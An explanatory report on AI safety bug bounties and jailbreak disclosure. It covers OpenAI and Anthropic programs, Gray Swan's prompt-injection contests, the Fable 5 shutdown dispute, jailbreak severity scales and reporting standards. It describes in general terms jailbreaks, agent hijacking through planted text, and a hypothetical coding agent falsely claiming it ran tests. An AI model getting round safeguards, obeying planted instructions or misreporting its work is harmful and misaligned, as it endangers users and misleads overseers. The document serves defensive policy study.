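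By 2025 OpenAI was running private bounties on biological risk. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. Hunters had to apply or be invited, and a nondisclosure agreement covered every prompt, reply, finding and message.

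The next version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April. It kept the $25,000 prize but cut the questions to five and limited testing to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Fewer questions make the task easier, other things being equal, so results from the two programs would be hard to compare even if both were public.

In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and the program will continue with later models. Applicants still have to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

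OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from these bounties, including how many people took part, how long they worked or whether anyone won. Outsiders therefore can't tell why OpenAI doubled the reward. It may have wanted to attract better hunters after nobody won, or to get more reports after somebody did.

### OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose a real risk of harm or abuse but do not count as security flaws (OpenAI 2026). Much of it concerns agents, systems that browse the web or use other software on a person's behalf. The clearest target is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. A hunter has to show that the planted text can make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, and that the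 attack works at least half the time. This threshold spares OpenAI from arguing over flukes, but it also excludes some serious attacks, since text on a popular web page could do a lot of damage even if it hijacked only one agent in five.

The program also accepts reports of agents doing forbidden things on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other harmful actions by agents if the hunter can show "plausible and material harm". It also covers leaks of company information, including information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade bans or bypass controls on automated use. The leaks seem to matter mainly to OpenAI, but ban evasion matters for safety because a banned user may be dangerous.

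Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's examples include getting the model to be rude or to repeat what any search engine would find. It refers researchers interested in more serious jailbreaks to its private campaigns. OpenAI may still reward an unlisted flaw that leads directly to user harm, provided there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This condition is close to the reason it gave in 2023 for paying nothing.

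OpenAI pays the maximum of $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems, and the report must include clear recommendations for a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. An outsider can often suggest how to fix a faulty permission check, but has much less information when the fault lies in a model's training. OpenAI decides each amount at its discretion. It does not appear to have published a full reward table or any results for this program. For the security bounty, however, Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities in almost three years.

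Security flaws can earn much more. OpenAI raised the maximum reward in its security program from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another increase in November 2026. The new maximum is about 23 times that of the Safety Bug Bounty and more than three times the biology reward, but it applies only to exceptional finds with every bonus added. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, less than a universal biology jailbreak. Reports of hijacked agents earn the least, though OpenAI can move a report from one program to the other, so some may earn security rates.

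### A contest run by a third party

Gray Swan, a security startup in Pittsburgh, runs contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. It relaunched its platform, the Arena, in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). New scenarios appeared each week until November 2. Participants attack agents in simulated environments, so a successful hijack harms no real user. A person must direct each agent used in the contest, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. These rules address one of the dangers Levermore raised, that a careless hunter might let a model loose on the open internet.

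An outside organizer can compare several companies' models under the same conditions, but Gray Swan is only partly independent of those companies. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the prizes, and Gray Swan also tests unreleased models for leading developers, sometimes in private contests under nondisclosure agreements.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first Arena, in 2024, could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become harder to break, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. In response, Gray Swan has added challenges for beginners and training certificates.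 Brundage and colleagues worried in 2020 that there might be too few hunters to provide much assurance, and better safeguards seem to make that problem worse.

### Behavior that earns little or nothing

Nearly all of this money goes to people who get past a safeguard or hijack an agent, and both kinds of failure involve an attacker. It would be much harder to earn a bounty by showing that a model nobody is attacking deceives its user or acquires more access than its task requires. Neither company names such behavior as a target in these programs, and neither offers the public bounty on dangerous capabilities that Levermore ranked first.

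OpenAI's catch-all category for harmful actions by agents comes closest to covering deception. Suppose a coding agent tells its user that it has run the tests on a program when it hasn't. A hunter could report this, but would have to show that the false statement could plausibly cause material harm. It would be even harder to show that the agent meant to deceive rather than made a mistake. For a jailbreak, Anthropic can write the questions in advance and compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards. Neither company has set out a comparable test for deception in its bounty terms.

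## Why is unsafe behavior harder to rate, fix and disclose than a software bug?

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in paying for jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared which reports from outsiders 264 companies that build AI products accept and refuse. They took the companies from product lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then searched websites and bounty platforms for their policies. At 96 companies (36%) they found no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws, and about 5% accepted reports of harmful content such as abuse or misinformation. Some companies that never mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. For example, the coding tool Cursor has patched a prompt injection flaw that its policy doesn't cover by name.

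### What counts as a flaw

Companies most often accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws. Piao and colleagues found that unauthorized data access was in scope in all 9 of its mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, harmful output in 10 of 22, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in 1 of 7.

Eight companies excluded AI problems for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five objected that hunters couldn't reproduce the failures reliably. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be impossible. The first reason holds when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when a user extracts instructions for a weapon, because the victims are people outside the session. The second reason applies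 equally to software bugs, which Google pays for even though nobody can remove them all from a large program.

Google also says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) disputes this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

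A better argument for a narrow scope is that people disagree about which requests an AI model should refuse, so a bounty that paid for every disputed answer would keep paying indefinitely. Ratings of other software don't face this disagreement in the same way: as Piao and colleagues point out, nobody expects a spelling checker to stop improving the grammar of an abusive letter. Yet disputed answers are the failures the public hears about most. Of 320 reported incidents involving companies in the study, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41%, though the database relies heavily on news coverage and so overrepresents the incidents journalists notice.

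The most workable approach is probably to pay for reports of a few well-defined failures and run a separate, unpaid channel for everything else. Piao and colleagues recommend at least tracking content problems through a dedicated channel. Such a channel only works if somebody reads the reports. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training program MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. The report included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

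### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement about the severity of one jailbreak took a leading AI model off the market for almost three weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organizations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Before the launch, Anthropic ran an outside bounty in which hunters spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said at the time that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

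Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also identifies Amazon's report as the trigger, but adds that at least five other companies called officials. It is less clear who started the conversation, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

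The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company got 90 minutes and no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering either model to foreign nationals without approval, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

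Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would halt new releases. Anthropic later tested other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small and much older Haiku 4.5.

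The government mostly faulted Anthropic's attitude. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. Officials also said that no other model posed a comparable threat, because none surpassed the level Mythos had reached. Nolan relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said they never raised the matter.

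Outside experts mostly criticized the government. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told Axios that the response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. The model had done work that defenders need. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

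Anthropic and the officials seem to have been measuring different things. Anthropic compared the output with what weaker models could produce, and by that measure the finding was trivial. Officials were worried about the model behind the safeguard. If one kind of request had got past the classifiers, they couldn't know on June 12 what else would. Their concern was reasonable, and testing could have resolved it, but the government had no standing process for judging a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, attributes the crisis largely to the lack of such a process.

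The bounty's result was also compatible with Amazon's. Hunters had looked for a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's researchers reported a narrow one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

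| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level help that existing tools can't give | Help that existing tools already give |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or tasks | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique can quickly mount an attack | An attack still takes skilled prompting and many retries |
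| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level represents several times more danger than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the resulting level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless textbook example of a database attack as CJS-0.

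Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers take over servers remotely. Suppose a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have entered systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed. The jailbreak's place on the scale would then have depended on the other three axes. Reviewers could have raised its level even if the technique worked on nothing else and scored zero for breadth, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed reasons for doing so.

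Now suppose the same jailbreak produces the same answer today. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring at CJS-0 even though the model's output hasn't changed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS, the software scale, which works differently. Log4Shell keeps its maximum CVSS base score of 10 because the base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of what scanners can detect.

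The Amazon report would probably rate CJS-0 under Anthropic's rule, which would settle the June dispute in favor of the company that drafted the scale. The rule is still sensible, because an attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what Haiku 4.5 can do. But one careless developer could lower the scores for jailbreaks of everyone else's models. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave the same help would drop to CJS-0.

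A bounty program that set rewards by CJS level could pay a hunter less for keeping a jailbreak secret than for posting it online, because the scale's discoverability factor scores secret techniques below public ones. That scoring makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond.

CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain the technique). Depth, which Anthropic's scale lacks, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also through an agent's long task. The larger difference is who does the scoring. CNAS wants two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Anthropic ran much the same comparison in June, but that was after the shutdown, and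 it had a stake in the result. If an outside body can make that comparison within a day or two, the choice of axes probably matters much less.

### What "fixed" can mean

To fix a software flaw, an engineer changes the faulty code, then reruns the bounty hunter's demonstration to confirm that it no longer works. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, because it had no faulty line of code to change. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

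A rate of 99% is less comforting against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.99^n,

which is about 63% for 100 attempts. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Someone who sets off a classifier 99 times also gives the company's monitors plenty to notice, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly for this purpose. The fix therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the classifier.

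The new classifier also has a drawback that few software patches have. It flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many more. The company had already set a wide "safety margin" for Fable 5, blocking requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A developer could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a block rate means little without the rate of mistaken refusals.

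Old jailbreaks can also work on new models. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for AI flaws, tried jailbreaks it already knew about on three successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The decline is encouraging, but the shutdown cut short the Fable 5 tests, so 11 is a minimum. The counts also don't show how many of the jailbreaks were dangerous. A claim that a jailbreak is fixed should therefore name the model and the date, and give both the share of attempts blocked and the share of harmless requests refused.

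Duplicate reports are harder to identify for unsafe behavior than for software bugs, which makes it harder to decide who gets paid. In a bug bounty, if one patch fixes two reported bugs, the company can usually treat the reports as duplicates and pay only for the first. But two jailbreaks that look nothing alike may exploit the same weakness in a classifier, and two that look almost identical may need separate fixes. A developer could retrain the classifier on the first report and see whether the second jailbreak still works. However, the person who reported the second would have to wait for the retraining, and the result would depend on how well the developer did it. A developer that made its classifier broader would also owe less money, because more reports would count as duplicates. The simplest remedy is to publish the rule for duplicates before the program opens, including whether an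 old technique that works on a new model counts as a new finding.

### Secrecy and publication

In software, coordinated disclosure usually means an embargo of a few months. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks set no end date for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that both companies' nondisclosure agreements can silence hunters indefinitely, and that Anthropic's bars them from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a hunter whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may warn the others.

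Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to how reports are graded. Each company judges reports of its own failures by a rubric that hunters can't see, and has a reason to score them low, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organization, FAR AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts that most hunters lack. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

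Developers have a good case for some secrecy. A successful report may contain weapons instructions, which stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model. The technique may also work on a competitor's model or the developer's next one. If nobody can be certain that a jailbreak is fixed, an embargo that lasts until the fix may never end. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before a fix would be dangerous, but they object to agreements that also hide its existence.

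Anthropic runs a more open program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a nondisclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing with Anthropic on when. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber reports more openly because the government pressured it. Pressure probably explains the program's timing, but cyber and biological risks also differ in how they can be fixed. If a jailbreak reveals a software vulnerability, the software's owner can patch it, but a recipe for a pathogen has no equivalent remedy.

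The proposed agreement would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but let hunters describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Hunters could also inform governments and other affected developers. This looks like the best available compromise, because the public can learn, without seeing the prompt, that a jailbreak existed, how severe it was and how long the company took to respond. The set period matters most because it lets hunters speak even if the company never finishes the fix.

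The two also want developers to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. A very detailed rubric would encourage hunters to chase points, as some did in Anthropic's first classifier test. An appeals process avoids that problem and would do more than a published rubric to keep the company's grading fair.

### Safer ways to report

In their 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute set out principles for such programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they recommend a clear scope, internal review, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing them. They distinguish "bypass bounty" from "bypass disclosure" programs, as Professional Security notes, so a company that can't afford rewards can still accept reports. They leave the hardest questions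 open, including how public a program should be and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used.

A researcher outside any program may have no legal protection. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But a company that excludes jailbreaks from its security program may also exclude them from its safe harbor, and trying to make a model produce harmful content usually breaks the terms of use. A company could fix this at little expense by extending its safe harbor to tests of its safeguards, whether or not it pays for the results. However, no company can waive criminal law. Some material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, can be illegal to possess for any reason, and a tester could produce it by accident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems and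 found that only one gave guidance on such material.

The 12 reporting systems also collect different information. One form has seven fields and another has 53, and only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most have a field for the model's name but not for its version or the product through which the reporter used it, details a developer needs to reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. It has six required fields, and reporters who prefer to handle the matter privately can download the report without sending it.

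FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make a developer answer it, and it offers no reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks by a common rubric and notify every affected company and the relevant governments under a time-limited embargo. It would pay bounty hunters from a fund supplied by the developers and publish figures on how long fixes take. Because it would hold working jailbreaks for many of the leading models in one place, it would need security at least as good as the developers' own.
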